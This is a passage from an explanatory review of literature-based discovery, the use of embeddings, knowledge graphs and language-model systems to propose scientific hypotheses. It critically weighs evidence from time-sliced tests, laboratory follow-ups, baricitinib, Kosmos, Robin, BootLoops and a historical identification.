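which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each compound they used the numbers that Word2vec assigns to a word as context, so the ranking estimates how likely the compound is to turn up near "thermoelectric" in some future abstract.

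A compound can rank highly because it appears near words that are also common in papers on thermoelectrics. One of the top predictions, a selenide of caesium, silver and gallium, tended to occur near "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic". These words are linking terms in the ABC sense. The embedding combines the evidence from all of them at once, and the researchers had to trace them afterwards to explain the prediction.

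Tshitoyan and colleagues first compared the ranking with existing calculations of the power factor, which measures how much electrical power a material can produce from a temperature difference. The top ten predictions averaged 40.8 microwatts per centimetre per kelvin squared, compared with 17.0 for known thermoelectrics and 11.5 for all the candidates. This is striking for a method trained only on text, but the power factors are simulated. A good thermoelectric also has to conduct heat poorly, which the power factor doesn't measure.

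They also ran time-sliced tests, in which a system is given only work published before a cut-off date and is scored against work published later. For each of 18 cut-off years, they trained a new embedding and recorded its 50 best predictions. On average, these materials were eight times as likely to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years as a randomly chosen unstudied material. They were three times as likely as a random material with a band gap, a property that most thermoelectrics have. The threefold figure better measures what the embedding adds, because any materials scientist would already know to look for a band gap.

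The best example is copper gallium telluride. It was among the top five predictions from abstracts published before 2009, and researchers reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012. It is now one of the best thermoelectrics known. Researchers suggested two more of the five as good thermoelectrics about eight or nine years after those two would first have entered the top five. Nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain toxic or expensive elements.

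The historical tests count a prediction as successful when the material appears in print with a thermoelectric keyword, so they measure whether researchers studied a material, not how well it performed. Of the first 150 predictions from the full set of abstracts, researchers had already studied 48 in papers that the team had not collected. This is encouraging about the ranking, but it means that almost a third of the predictions were not new.

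### Modelling the researchers

Tshitoyan and colleagues used the contents of abstracts but ignored who had written them. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, added the authors. In their network, each paper connects its authors with the materials and properties in its title or abstract. A program takes random walks through this network. Each walk starts at a property, moves to a random paper that mentions it, then to a material or an author from that paper, then to another paper with the same material or author, and so on. A walk that passes through an author imitates how a scientist might think of testing a material for something new because they or a colleague have worked with it. Sourati and Evans treated each walk as a sentence, removed the authors' names and trained an embedding on the result.

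With 2001 as the cut-off, the top 50 predictions from this embedding were on average about twice as accurate as those from word embeddings for three electrical properties of materials, including thermoelectricity. The gap was wider for COVID-19, where 38 per cent of the drugs and vaccines predicted with this embedding entered clinical trials within 12 months, compared with 10 per cent of those predicted with word embeddings.

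Only part of this improvement came from modelling people. For materials, the method still did substantially better than word embeddings when the walks almost never passed through authors. Sourati and Evans suspect that vague words in titles and abstracts mislead Word2vec, and their network leaves those words out.

A drug's entry into a trial also shows only that doctors thought it was worth testing. Few papers had connected progesterone with coronaviruses before 2020, for example, but the random walks often reached it through research on immunology and on differences in disease between men and women. Two trials then tested it, partly because fewer women than men were dying of COVID-19. The prediction would have counted as a success even if progesterone had no effect.

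Sourati and Evans say that their model works by predicting what scientists will think of. That makes it useful for forecasting, but there is little benefit in a machine proposing a hypothesis that somebody is about to test anyway. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* they therefore also measured the density of experts who work on both a material and a property, dividing the number of researchers who have published on both by the number who have published on either. If 1,000 people have written about the property and 500 about the material, with 50 in both groups, the density is 50 / 1,450, or about 3 per cent. Discoveries tended to come sooner where the density was higher. This relationship was strong for the electrical properties and COVID-19 but weak for most other diseases.

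They then used the model in reverse, to find plausible hypotheses that researchers were unlikely to reach. A setting called beta controls how the program weighs scientific plausibility against distance from existing experts. At 0 it considers only plausibility. Negative values favour ideas close to existing experts, and positive values favour ideas far from them, which Sourati and Evans call "alien". The extremes of −1 and 1 ignore scientific merit altogether, according to their preprint on this part of the work, *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery* (2022).

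In an earlier preprint, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021), the alien candidates for thermoelectric materials kept high calculated power factors except at very high values of beta. Fewer predictions matched later discoveries as beta rose, as expected if the program is avoiding the places where people look. But this also means that a time-sliced test can't distinguish a good idea that everyone has neglected from a bad one. The support for the alien hypotheses comes from theoretical calculations, such as power factors for materials and similarities between proteins for drugs, and laboratories would still have to test them.

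The forecasts also depend on technical choices. Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*, reran the thermoelectric and COVID-19 tests with different numbers of random walks. Adding walks sometimes made the predictions worse, and the best number usually became clear only after the later discoveries had come out. To choose a number without that hindsight, they rank the candidates twice, once by similarity to the property and once by similarity to materials that already have it, and pick the number of walks at which agreement between the two rankings levels off. On average this came within 1.86 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. They also cite a test on a network of concepts from AI research, in which programs using hand-designed measures of the network predicted new links better than newer programs using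 embeddings.

### Hypotheses in sentences

All these programs output a pair of concepts, sometimes with a relation between them. Swanson's hypothesis contained much more, including which features of the blood the oil should change and why that should help. In 2025, Verspoor and co-authors analysed a knowledge graph built for a recent discovery system and found that reducing papers to pairwise relations also damages the inferences a program can draw from them.

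A fixed vocabulary is also a limitation. Kastrin and colleagues point out that relying on medical catalogues confines a search to subjects the catalogues cover well. Embeddings have a milder form of this problem, because a word must appear often enough before it can have an embedding. In the abstracts that Tshitoyan and colleagues collected, "topological insulator", the name of a class of materials that conduct electricity only on their surfaces, did not appear often enough until 2011.

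Researchers first used language models to improve individual steps of the older procedure. Kastrin's group, for example, used one called BERT to select accurate predications for a knowledge graph of possible COVID-19 drugs. Later systems generate the hypothesis itself. In Wang and colleagues' SciMON, the user supplies a context in ordinary language and the model writes a sentence proposing an idea. The system compares the idea with published work, and the model revises it until it is different enough.

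The comparison depends on retrieval, which searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The passages need not share any words with the question, because the search can compare embeddings of whole passages. Retrieval gives the model access to papers that it did not see in training or does not reproduce reliably, and it lets a reader check the evidence. The procedure has no list of permitted concepts, so it can also work outside medicine. Kastrin and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which most published social science hypotheses could be put into a form that suits literature-based discovery.

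A hypothesis written as a sentence can include the dose, the type of patient and the proposed mechanism, and each of these can be wrong. A language model can also write a convincing argument in which one of the links has no support in any paper, so somebody still has to read the sources. Link prediction scores every pair, so a user can see where a rejected idea ranked, while a language model typically writes a few hypotheses and does not rank the ones it never produced. Its training data may also include the later papers that a time-sliced test is supposed to hide, which makes it harder to tell how many of its proposals are new.

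## How many of the links that programs propose are new and true?

There is no good estimate of the share of proposed links that are both new and true. To measure it, researchers would have to draw a random sample from a program's proposals and test every one in a laboratory or clinic, which is slow and expensive. They have mostly used cheaper tests, checking whether a program can recover a known discovery or predict links published after a cut-off date. A few teams have also run new experiments, but only on a handful of proposals picked by experts.

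### Recovering known discoveries

In the most common test, researchers give a program only the papers published before a known discovery and check whether it proposes that discovery. Very few discoveries are available for this test. *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery* identifies seven that earlier studies had tried to replicate, all made by Swanson, alone or with Smalheiser. For some of these, earlier abstracts already mentioned both concepts. The researchers had to remove 27 abstracts that mentioned both arginine and somatomedin C, and 25 that mentioned both oestrogen and Alzheimer's disease, before testing whether a program could discover those links.

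Kostoff objected that knowing the answer guided the search in the early replications, and the same objection applies to later ones. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2014), in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery*, searched records from before 1986 for partners for Raynaud's disease. Fish oil ranked 141st when they used all 1,852 linking terms, and 45th when they kept only the more promising terms, counted them by a stricter rule and restricted the targets to elements, ions, isotopes, vitamins and lipids. Earlier researchers had used the same restriction, and everyone who used it knew that it would keep fish oil and magnesium.

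The program did better on migraine, where it ranked magnesium first. But the test doesn't assess the other proposals. Carbon and nitrogen were among the top three candidates for Raynaud's disease, and a test that checks only for fish oil doesn't count them as errors.

A search without such filters can give very different results. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, ranked everything in his database that shared associations with each disease. Fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's disease when he counted shared associations, and 1,512th when he used a measure related to PMI. Magnesium came 166th for migraine by the first method and 458th by the second. The second method did worse on the recovery test, although its candidates seemed more specific and therefore better. Wren thought it made little sense to judge a program by whether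 it reproduced Swanson's hypotheses, because that assumes Swanson's route was the correct one.

The answers in these test cases are also uncertain. The fish oil trial in Albany was small, and Wren cites a preliminary 1994 study in which fish oil had no significant effect on Raynaud's attacks in people with mixed cryoglobulinaemia, a disorder in which proteins in the blood clump together in the cold. That is compatible with the Albany trial, which found a benefit only in primary Raynaud's. Other test cases were chosen because they turned out well, and proposals that failed are less likely to be chosen. For example, the developers of *Anni 2.0*, a text-mining tool, chose to reproduce a literature-based proposal to treat hepatitis C with thalidomide because experiments had recently seemed to support it.

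### Time-sliced tests

A time-sliced test, which scores a program against papers published after a cut-off date, avoids some of these problems. Thilakaratne and colleagues consider this the most objective test in the field, because it scores the whole output, can start from many concepts (100 in one study) and allows direct comparison between programs. The usual scores are precision, the share of the program's predictions that later appeared, and recall, the share of the later links that the program had predicted.

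*Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Sony AI that combines a knowledge graph of 254,806 biomedical concepts and about 7.1 million statements with a language model that reads sentences about each concept. Given two concepts, the system predicts which of 23 relations hold between them, for example that a drug prevents a disease. With a cut-off of 2020 and equal weight for every type of relation, its precision was 53.8 per cent and its recall 60.7 per cent, compared with 6.1 and 6.9 per cent for random guessing.

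Hakken's precision of 53.8 per cent appears to measure only how well it identifies the type of connection between test pairs that researchers did link in print after 2020. Random guesses were right 18 per cent of the time when common relations counted for more, which could not happen if most of the pairs had no link. In real use the program also has to find the few linked pairs among a great many unlinked ones, so the figure does not mean that half of its proposals come true.

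Another concern is that the language model's training data may include later findings. Its developers released it in May 2024, after the period covered by the test, and Besold and colleagues do not know when its training data end. They think it very unlikely that later findings leaked into the predictions, but that seems optimistic for a model trained on a large amount of internet text. Leakage probably isn't the main reason for the good scores, though, because an earlier version of the system without a language model did about as well overall, with higher precision (60.2 per cent) and lower recall (46.1 per cent).

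The team also trained the system on papers up to 1990, 2000 and 2010 and measured recall over each following decade. Recall fell by only about 8 per cent between the first two years and the last two, and stayed well above that of a baseline with randomly shuffled scores. This suggests that published papers contain information about links that researchers will not publish for many years.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BioVerge*, ran a harder test of a language model, using 177 statements about diabetes that first appeared in 2024. The model received two concepts, such as heavy metals and diabetic eye disease, and had to name the relation between them. It could search almost 9 million earlier publications, then criticise and revise its answer. The best version matched the published relation in 38.4 per cent of cases. A simpler program that gave the model relevant articles and asked for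 an answer did so in 43.4 per cent.

These scores are poor. Yang and colleagues' scheme allows only three relations between a disease and a chemical, a gene or a genetic variant (for a chemical, "associate", "cause" and "treat"), so guessing would be right about a third of the time. With 177 questions, 38.4 per cent could easily be luck, while 43.4 per cent is probably a little better than chance. The model was GPT-4o mini, which was small even in 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

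Better scores would still not settle whether the links are true, because publication is an imperfect measure of truth. A program that predicted in the 1980s that oestrogen protects against Alzheimer's disease would have scored a success, because researchers went on to publish many favourable studies, but later randomised evidence went against the claim. Tests can also count true links as failures. The test of word embeddings would have counted copper gallium telluride as a failure if it had ended in 2011, a year before researchers reported the material as a thermoelectric.

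For this reason Besold and colleagues call precision "fundamentally ill-defined" in a time-sliced test and prefer recall. But a program can raise its recall by predicting more links, and someone deciding whether to spend a year testing a proposed link needs to know the program's precision.

### The base rate

The precision of a real search depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of true claims among all the claims being considered. Suppose that 1 untested pair in 1,000 is real, and that a program passes 80 per cent of the real pairs and only 1 per cent of the false ones. Among a million pairs:

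- 1,000 are real, and the program passes 800 of them.
- 999,000 are false, and the program passes 9,990 of them.

The share of passed pairs that are real is

800 / (800 + 9,990) ≈ 7.4 per cent.

About 13 of every 14 proposals are wrong, although the program rejects 99 per cent of the false pairs. It is still useful, because it raises the chance that a pair is real from 0.1 per cent to 7.4 per cent. A laboratory would need to test about 13 or 14 proposals to find a real one, compared with about 1,000 pairs chosen at random.

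If the program passed only 0.1 per cent of false pairs, the share would rise to about 44 per cent. It would rise to about the same level if the program were unchanged but searched a field where 1 pair in 100 is real. An expert who picks a promising field can therefore help as much as a tenfold reduction in the program's false positives. The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows the rate for biomedical concepts in general. The rate is probably much lower for an unrestricted search, because the medical catalogue contains about 500 billion possible pairs of concepts.

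When few of the proposed links are real, a positive experiment still leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose a laboratory tests all 10,790 proposals with an experiment that detects 80 per cent of real links and gives a positive result for 5 per cent of false ones. It would get positive results for 640 real links and about 500 false ones, so a link with a positive result would have only about a 56 per cent chance of being real. A positive result in a second, independent experiment would raise this to about 95 per cent.

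### Tests in the laboratory

Wren, Bekeredjian and colleagues (2004), in *Knowledge discovery by automated identification and ranking of implicit relationships*, ran one of the first laboratory tests of a link that a program had proposed. They built a network of genes, diseases, symptoms and chemicals from 12 million MEDLINE records, linking any two that occurred in the same record, and searched it for chemicals that might affect cardiac hypertrophy, a harmful thickening of the heart muscle. The network linked 2,102 items to the condition directly and another 19,718 through intermediates, which was most of the network. They ranked these by dividing the number of intermediates each item shared with the condition by the number expected by chance.

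The top three chemicals were, in order, endotoxins (bacterial poisons), morphine and chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic drug. The team rejected endotoxins because they are a class of substances that already have large effects on the heart, and morphine because it would have made the mice sleepy and reduced their feeding. To test chlorpromazine, they gave 18 mice isoproterenol, a drug that thickens the heart, and gave 8 of them chlorpromazine as well. The weight of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, rose by an average of 11 per cent in the mice on both drugs and 51 per cent in the other ten.

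The result is promising but weaker than it looks. Wren and colleagues reported a significant reduction in all four of their measures of thickening, but one of the reductions had only p < 0.12. They also used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the expected direction as evidence. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values and leave only the weight of the left ventricle below the usual threshold of 0.05. The mechanism was also unexpected, because chlorpromazine was a plausible candidate partly because it blocks alpha receptors, which respond to adrenaline, but isoproterenol acts on beta receptors. The team said confirming the effect would need further work.

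A series of studies tested more proposals, this time about which kinases act on p53, a protein that suppresses tumours. Kinases are enzymes that change the activity of other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. In 2014, a team from IBM and Baylor College of Medicine, led by Scott Spangler, published a system called KnIT that ranked kinases by the words used about them in the literature. According to The Hospitalist, the team gave KnIT papers published up to 2003, and it extracted 74 kinases, 10 of them already known to act on p53. Researchers later found that nine more of the 74 did, and KnIT had predicted seven of those. How good this result is depends on how many of the 64 kinases not already known to act on p53 KnIT predicted in total. If it predicted half of them, chance alone would have given four or five of the nine.

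The laboratory follow-up, *Literature-based automated discovery of tumor suppressor p53 phosphorylation and inhibition by NEK2* (2018), is stronger evidence. The researchers found that many of the best-ranked kinases attached phosphate to p53 (p-value 0.005), and identified six likely new p53 kinases. They studied one, NEK2, in detail and found that it attached phosphate to p53 both in the test tube and in living cells, and inhibited p53's function. The task suited a program because the base rate was high. People have more than 500 kinases, and by 2014 researchers knew of 33 that act on p53, about 1 in 15. The question was also precise and the experiment relatively cheap, so the team could test several candidates instead of one.

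Hakken's developers published the size of the list from which they chose. The system produced 1,543,297 hypotheses about genes related to ageing that passed its confidence threshold. The team filtered these for plausible mechanisms, biologists picked three that interested them, and an independent laboratory tested them. It found support for two:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The tumour suppressor gene TP53 affects the activity of BAMBI, a gene involved in cell signalling | BAMBI activity rose when the laboratory raised p53 levels |
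| The enzyme RAF1 reduces the activity of TNF, a gene that promotes inflammation | TNF activity rose in cells treated with a RAF1 inhibitor |
| The enzyme SOAT1 affects the activity of STAT3, a gene that helps to control other genes | No effect found |

The second result is ambiguous because the treated cells also showed signs that the inhibitor had activated the RAF1 pathway, as some such drugs do. If it did, the rise in TNF would suggest that RAF1 increases TNF activity, the opposite of the prediction. Besold and colleagues describe the result as confirming a functional relationship between RAF1 and TNF, which is a weaker claim than Hakken's prediction.

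Two successes out of three are also weak evidence about the other 1.5 million hypotheses. Even if the three had been a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 9 to 99 per cent. They were not random, because the filters and the biologists had selected the most plausible. Testing 50 hypotheses chosen at random from the list would give a much better estimate.

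### Baricitinib

The best-known clinical success is baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Early in 2020 BenevolentAI, a London company, searched its knowledge graph for approved drugs that might treat COVID-19 by blocking AAK1, an enzyme that helps viruses enter cells. Baricitinib stood out because it inhibits AAK1 at ordinary doses and also reduces inflammation by blocking Janus kinases, a different group of enzymes. The company's researchers proposed it in a letter to *The Lancet* that February.

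Three large randomised trials followed. In the first, with 1,033 hospital patients, those who took baricitinib with the antiviral drug remdesivir recovered in a median of 7 days, compared with 8 days for those on remdesivir alone. The second, with 1,525 patients, missed its main goal of reducing the share who needed more breathing support or died, but 8 per cent of patients on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13 per cent on placebo. The British RECOVERY trial, with 8,156 patients, found a smaller benefit. About 12 per cent of those on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14 per cent on usual care.

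So the proposal was correct and probably saved lives. It is less clear that the drug works for the reason that led BenevolentAI to it. Dexamethasone and tocilizumab also damp the immune response and reduced deaths from COVID-19, and neither is thought to stop the virus entering cells. Baricitinib's benefit therefore probably came mostly from reducing inflammation, and doctors might well have tried Janus kinase inhibitors like it for that purpose without a knowledge graph. BenevolentAI still deserves credit for proposing a specific drug within weeks of the outbreak.

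BenevolentAI also used its platform to choose the biological target of a later product, an eczema ointment called BEN-2293. In 2023 the company announced that the ointment had been safe in a mid-stage trial but had not reduced itching or inflammation significantly more than placebo. Most drugs fail in clinical trials, however researchers choose them. One success and one failure are too few to establish a success rate, but anyone who counts only baricitinib will overestimate how often the approach works.

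### Errors in the published links

Even a perfect program would make mistakes because some of the published findings it combines are false. In 2019 Danchin, Rzhetsky and Evans checked 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene against a large set of standardised experiments on human cells. Claims from a single paper agreed with the experiments only 19 per cent more often than expected by chance, compared with 45.5 per cent for claims that appeared in several papers.

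These figures suggest that a single published claim is weak evidence that an effect will hold in other conditions, yet a program that joins two papers assumes that it will. They don't show that most of the claims are false, because a drug may affect a gene in liver cells at one dose and not in breast cells at another, and the standardised experiments make errors of their own. Danchin and colleagues also found that claims were less reliable when they came from closely connected groups that shared authors and methods. In 2022, Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans used this kind of information to estimate which claims about gene regulation were true. They gave more weight to findings from independent and varied teams, and their estimates predicted the results of large-scale experiments better than taking the literature at face value did.

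Unreliable links do more damage in combination. If A–B and B–C each hold with probability 0.7 and are independent, both hold with probability

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

A chain of three such links holds with probability 0.34. Programs also misread papers. Going by the evaluation described earlier, SemRep would extract both statements in a pair correctly about 53 per cent of the time, and both would be correctly extracted and true about 26 per cent of the time. Even when both statements are true, A might not affect C.

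Several linking terms can make up for the uncertainty of each path. If three independent paths connect A to C and each holds with probability 0.49, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.51³, or about 87 per cent. This is a good reason to rank candidates by their number of linking terms, provided the paths are independent.

If a laboratory tests a link, finds nothing and doesn't publish, the pair looks exactly like one that nobody has tested, and a program may keep proposing it. Antidepressant trials are a well-documented example of how much can be missing. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues reported on 74 of these trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Drug companies had published 37 of the 38 that the agency considered positive. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published as negative.

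Paper mills add links that no experiment supports. These businesses produce fake or low-quality papers and sell authorship to researchers who need publications. In 2025 Reese Richardson and colleagues at Northwestern University estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature as a whole was doubling about every 15 years. Another team trained a program on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill articles and applied it to 2.6 million papers on cancer. It flagged about 10 per cent of them. Resembling a fake paper doesn't prove fraud, so this figure is only an estimate. Publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, but they remove only a small part of what paper mills produce.

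Literature-based discovery is especially vulnerable to these articles. Many of them follow a template in which a little-studied gene affects the growth of some cancer, which is the kind of statement that programs extract. Because few papers cover an obscure gene, a fake one may be the only source of a link. Measures such as PMI and Adamic/Adar also give extra weight to rare concepts, so they can push a fabricated link up the rankings. The work of Danchin and Belikov suggests that counting the independent teams behind each link would help. Hakken doesn't yet do this, because its graph records only the first time a statement appears. Besold and colleagues would like to add the number of supporting papers.

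## What have language models found by reading published work?

Language models have found a few things in published work that later checks supported. The best-documented are a way in which pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a possible drug for an eye disease and the identity of the artist who drew an album in 1808. In most of these cases, the answer was one or two short steps from what was already in print. The developers or users picked these cases because they turned out well, so the cases don't show how often a model's ideas are right. Studies of larger samples suggest that many supposedly new ideas are copies, and that models are right less often when asked for new ideas.

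### The co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Many have a head, which holds the DNA, and a tail, which attaches to the bacterium and largely determines which species the phage can infect. Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called phage satellites, spread by using parts from phages. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his colleagues studied a family of satellites that build their own heads but not tails. They wanted to know how nearly identical satellites had got into several species of bacteria even though a typical phage infects only one or a few.

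The team found that the satellites leave the cell as heads without tails, and that these heads attach to tails from different phages, so a head can enter whatever species its new tail recognises. Before publishing this, Penadés put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system that Google announced in February 2025 and built on its Gemini 2.0 language model. After two days the system returned five hypotheses, and its top-ranked one was that the satellites use tails from a range of phages. Penadés told the BBC that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it didn't.

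In the co-scientist, one program searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, others criticise and revise them, and another compares them in pairs through simulated debates. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players, and the ratings of hypotheses A and B give the probability that A wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A 200-point lead in the rating corresponds to a 76 per cent chance of winning. The rating measures how persuasive an argument is to the model. Google reported that higher-rated answers were more often correct on a set of hard science questions, but the answers to those questions were already known.

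New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the team had given its 2023 paper to the system. The paper's title said that the satellites steal phage tails "to spread in nature". Anyone who knew this, and knew that tails determine the host, needed only one more inference to reach the answer. The team had not made that inference because it thought a satellite could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. The system may have overlooked this apparent limit. Penadés said that all the pieces were already published and that the system had put them together.

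This makes it a good example of the ABC model and a fair success for the system, since the answer was not in its training data and experts had missed it for some time. But the people who wrote the question knew the answer and chose the background material. Kostoff raised the same objection to the early replications of Swanson's work. News reports compared the system's two days with the team's ten years, but this is misleading because the team spent much of that time on experiments. Without those experiments, nobody would have known which of the five hypotheses was right. Penadés said that all five made sense and that his group had started working on one it had never considered.

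Google's other examples included liver fibrosis, or scarring. The co-scientist proposed three targets among the proteins that control gene activity, and Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford found that drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small clumps of lab-grown human liver tissue. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that all of these drugs were already well established as treatments against fibrosis in the laboratory, and that nothing in the result was new.

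### Robin and ripasudil

Dry age-related macular degeneration is a common cause of blindness in older people. It damages the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that supports the light-sensing cells and clears away the debris they shed. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, described Robin, a system that combines programs that search the literature with one that analyses data. Robin proposed treating the disease by making the epithelial cells clear away more debris, suggested a test in cultured cells and listed drugs to try.

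FutureHouse's scientists did the laboratory work. One compound that helped in the first round blocks ROCK, a group of enzymes involved in the cell's internal skeleton. Robin analysed the results and proposed more candidates, including ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan have prescribed as eye drops for glaucoma since 2014. Ripasudil also made the cells take up more debris. Another experiment Robin suggested found higher activity of ABCA1, the gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. This is a possible mechanism, because fatty deposits build up under the retina in the disease.

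FutureHouse's claim that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration may be true, but it is narrow. In 2015 Zandi and colleagues connected ROCK with macular degeneration through its effects on immune cells, and in 2016 Croze and colleagues reported that ROCK inhibitors help retinal pigment epithelial cells to attach, multiply and close wounds. Aerie's ROCK inhibitor had also entered an early trial in people with the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels leak under the retina. Robin added a specific drug for the dry form and a reason why it might work.

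The evidence also comes only from cells in a dish, and from the laboratory that built the system. It doesn't show that the drug slows vision loss, or that eye drops would deliver enough of it to the back of the eye. Ripasudil is at roughly the same stage as arginine was when Swanson proposed it, though a cell experiment supports ripasudil.

A more recent chemistry project tested many more proposals. Inc. Russia reports that Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one used Gemini 4 Argon and Maria, a platform that runs a robotic laboratory, to develop a way of making carbon–carbon bonds by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule. The scientists let the system choose the research direction, and it planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes. Most of the reactions failed at first. Chemists found that some starting materials were incompatible and helped adjust the conditions, and after 31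 days the project had produced 52 compounds. Two large commercial catalogues had no exact match for 39 of them, but compounds missing from a catalogue aren't necessarily useful, and chemists can make many of those by known methods. The more valuable claim is that the new method combines several steps in one vessel and uses a reagent less than a tenth the price of the specialised alternative.

### Which of Kosmos's statements were wrong?

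Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025. The user supplies a data set and a goal. Kosmos then runs for up to 12 hours, reading about 1,500 papers and writing about 42,000 lines of code, and produces a report in which every statement cites either a paper or a piece of code. Edison asked independent scientists to check 102 statements from three of these reports. The scientists judged 81 of them (79.4 per cent) accurate.

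| Kind of statement | Accurate | Checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining results | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |

The interpretations failed most often, and users would most want to rely on them because they explain what the analyses and papers mean together. There were only 19, so their true accuracy rate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 36 to 77 per cent. Citations help readers check the other two kinds of statement, by rerunning the code or opening the paper, but they can't establish whether an interpretation follows from the evidence. Edison itself warned that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

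Edison highlighted seven discoveries. Three reproduced findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos had not opened during the run, and Edison described the other four as new. The company reported that its collaborators estimated a long run did the equivalent of six months of their work. This estimate comes from people working with the developer, and it excludes the time needed to find the one in five statements that are wrong.

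### Carrying methods between fields

Davies included solutions to analogous problems in his list of undiscovered knowledge. Researchers in two fields can work on the same mathematical problem without knowing it, because they use different names and symbols. The equation they share is the linking term in the ABC model, but a program that looks for shared words would miss it.

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist and visiting researcher at Anthropic, has used the company's model Claude to look for such cases. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped assigning Claude the problems he wanted solved and let it look for problems that suited it. The result was BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. It began with integrals that physicists need to predict the results of particle collisions, and calculated 30 of them, including 15 that nobody had calculated before.

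Claude then looked for similar mathematics elsewhere. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* reports that the work led to 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. One manuscript, with the evolutionary biologist Scott Edwards, concerns the family tree of humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. According to UA.News' *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints*, it shows that two possible patterns of relationship have exactly the same probability. Exact methods matter here because a numerical estimate can show only that two probabilities are close, not that they are equal.

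The Medicare manuscript is the easiest to follow without specialist knowledge. Medicare is the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, and many of its members choose a plan run by a private insurer. The government rates these plans from one to five stars and pays bonuses to those with at least four. To rate a plan, it converts the plan's score on each measure, such as the share of members screened for cancer, into stars. For most measures, it sets the thresholds with a statistical method that sorts the scores into five groups, keeping the scores within each group as close together as possible.

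The method, called Ward's clustering, starts with every score in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the total squared distance of the scores from their group averages. It never undoes a merger, so it can miss the grouping with the smallest total. Suppose that four plans score 60, 70, 79 and 89 and that there are only two ratings. Ward's method first merges 70 and 79, because they are closest, and then adds either 60 or 89 to that pair. If it adds 60, the groups are {60, 70, 79} and {89}, and the total is about 181. The groups {60, 70} and {79, 89} have a total of only 100, and they give the plan that scored 79 the higher rating.

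The manuscript calculates optimal thresholds for the five ratings. The mathematics is old, as W. D. Fisher published a way to find the best grouping of numbers on a line in 1958. The new part seems to be the observation that an exact answer matters for the government's ratings. UA.News reports the manuscript's estimate that the optimal thresholds could have saved taxpayers about $1 billion in 2025–2027. The health policy organisation KFF put the bonuses at no less than $12.7 billion for 2025 alone, so the saving would be around 3 per cent of bonuses. New thresholds would raise some plans' ratings and lower others', so some of the money would only move between insurers, and insurers might also change their behaviour. The thresholds matter enough to insurers that SCAN Health Plan sued over how the government had calculated them, and won in 2024.

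The other manuscripts include a model of how trees in a forest grow and reproduce, an analysis of 5.7 billion pairs of human mutations and a database of word stress in 6,072 languages. Nearly all of the evidence about their quality comes from Schwartz and his co-authors. Schwartz acknowledges that Claude's results outside physics were often correct but unremarkable. An ecologist told him that one of them would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped him improve it. NDTV Profit reports that Schwartz can judge Claude's claims in his own field but tends to agree with it in fields he doesn't know. This is a serious problem for a method that depends on crossing between fields, because nobody is an expert in all 18.

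UA.News reports that BootLoops also tends to rely on older and frequently cited papers. People in a field have already read those, so the tool may be weakest on less-read papers, where most undiscovered knowledge should be.

### The album of 1808

Yale University's library holds an album of drawings of landscapes and settlements that an unknown artist visited on a journey in 1808. Mark Humphries, a historian of Canada at Wilfrid Laurier University, asked an OpenAI model to identify the artist. Inc. Russia reports that the model, which it calls GPT-6.2 Astra, took 22 minutes to suggest the vicomte de Chabot, a French aristocrat.

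An important clue, a footnote in a 2014 dissertation about refugees from the French Revolution, led to archival material that specialists in Canadian history hardly knew about. Humphries requested the documents himself and found a diary entry for 18 June 1808 in which de Chabot described drawing Fort St Joseph. The album contains a drawing of the fort. The 162-page diary also describes the lives of fur traders in North America.

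This is better evidence than most of the laboratory cases provide, because a person checked the proposal against a source written at the time, and the entry matches the album in date, place and subject. Half of the answer was in a library and the other half in an archive, and the only published link between them that the model is known to have used was a footnote in a dissertation on a different subject. Neither a historian of Canada nor a historian of the French Revolution would have had much reason to look at both the dissertation and the album. Models are well suited to this kind of search because they can quickly read material that is irrelevant to almost every question.

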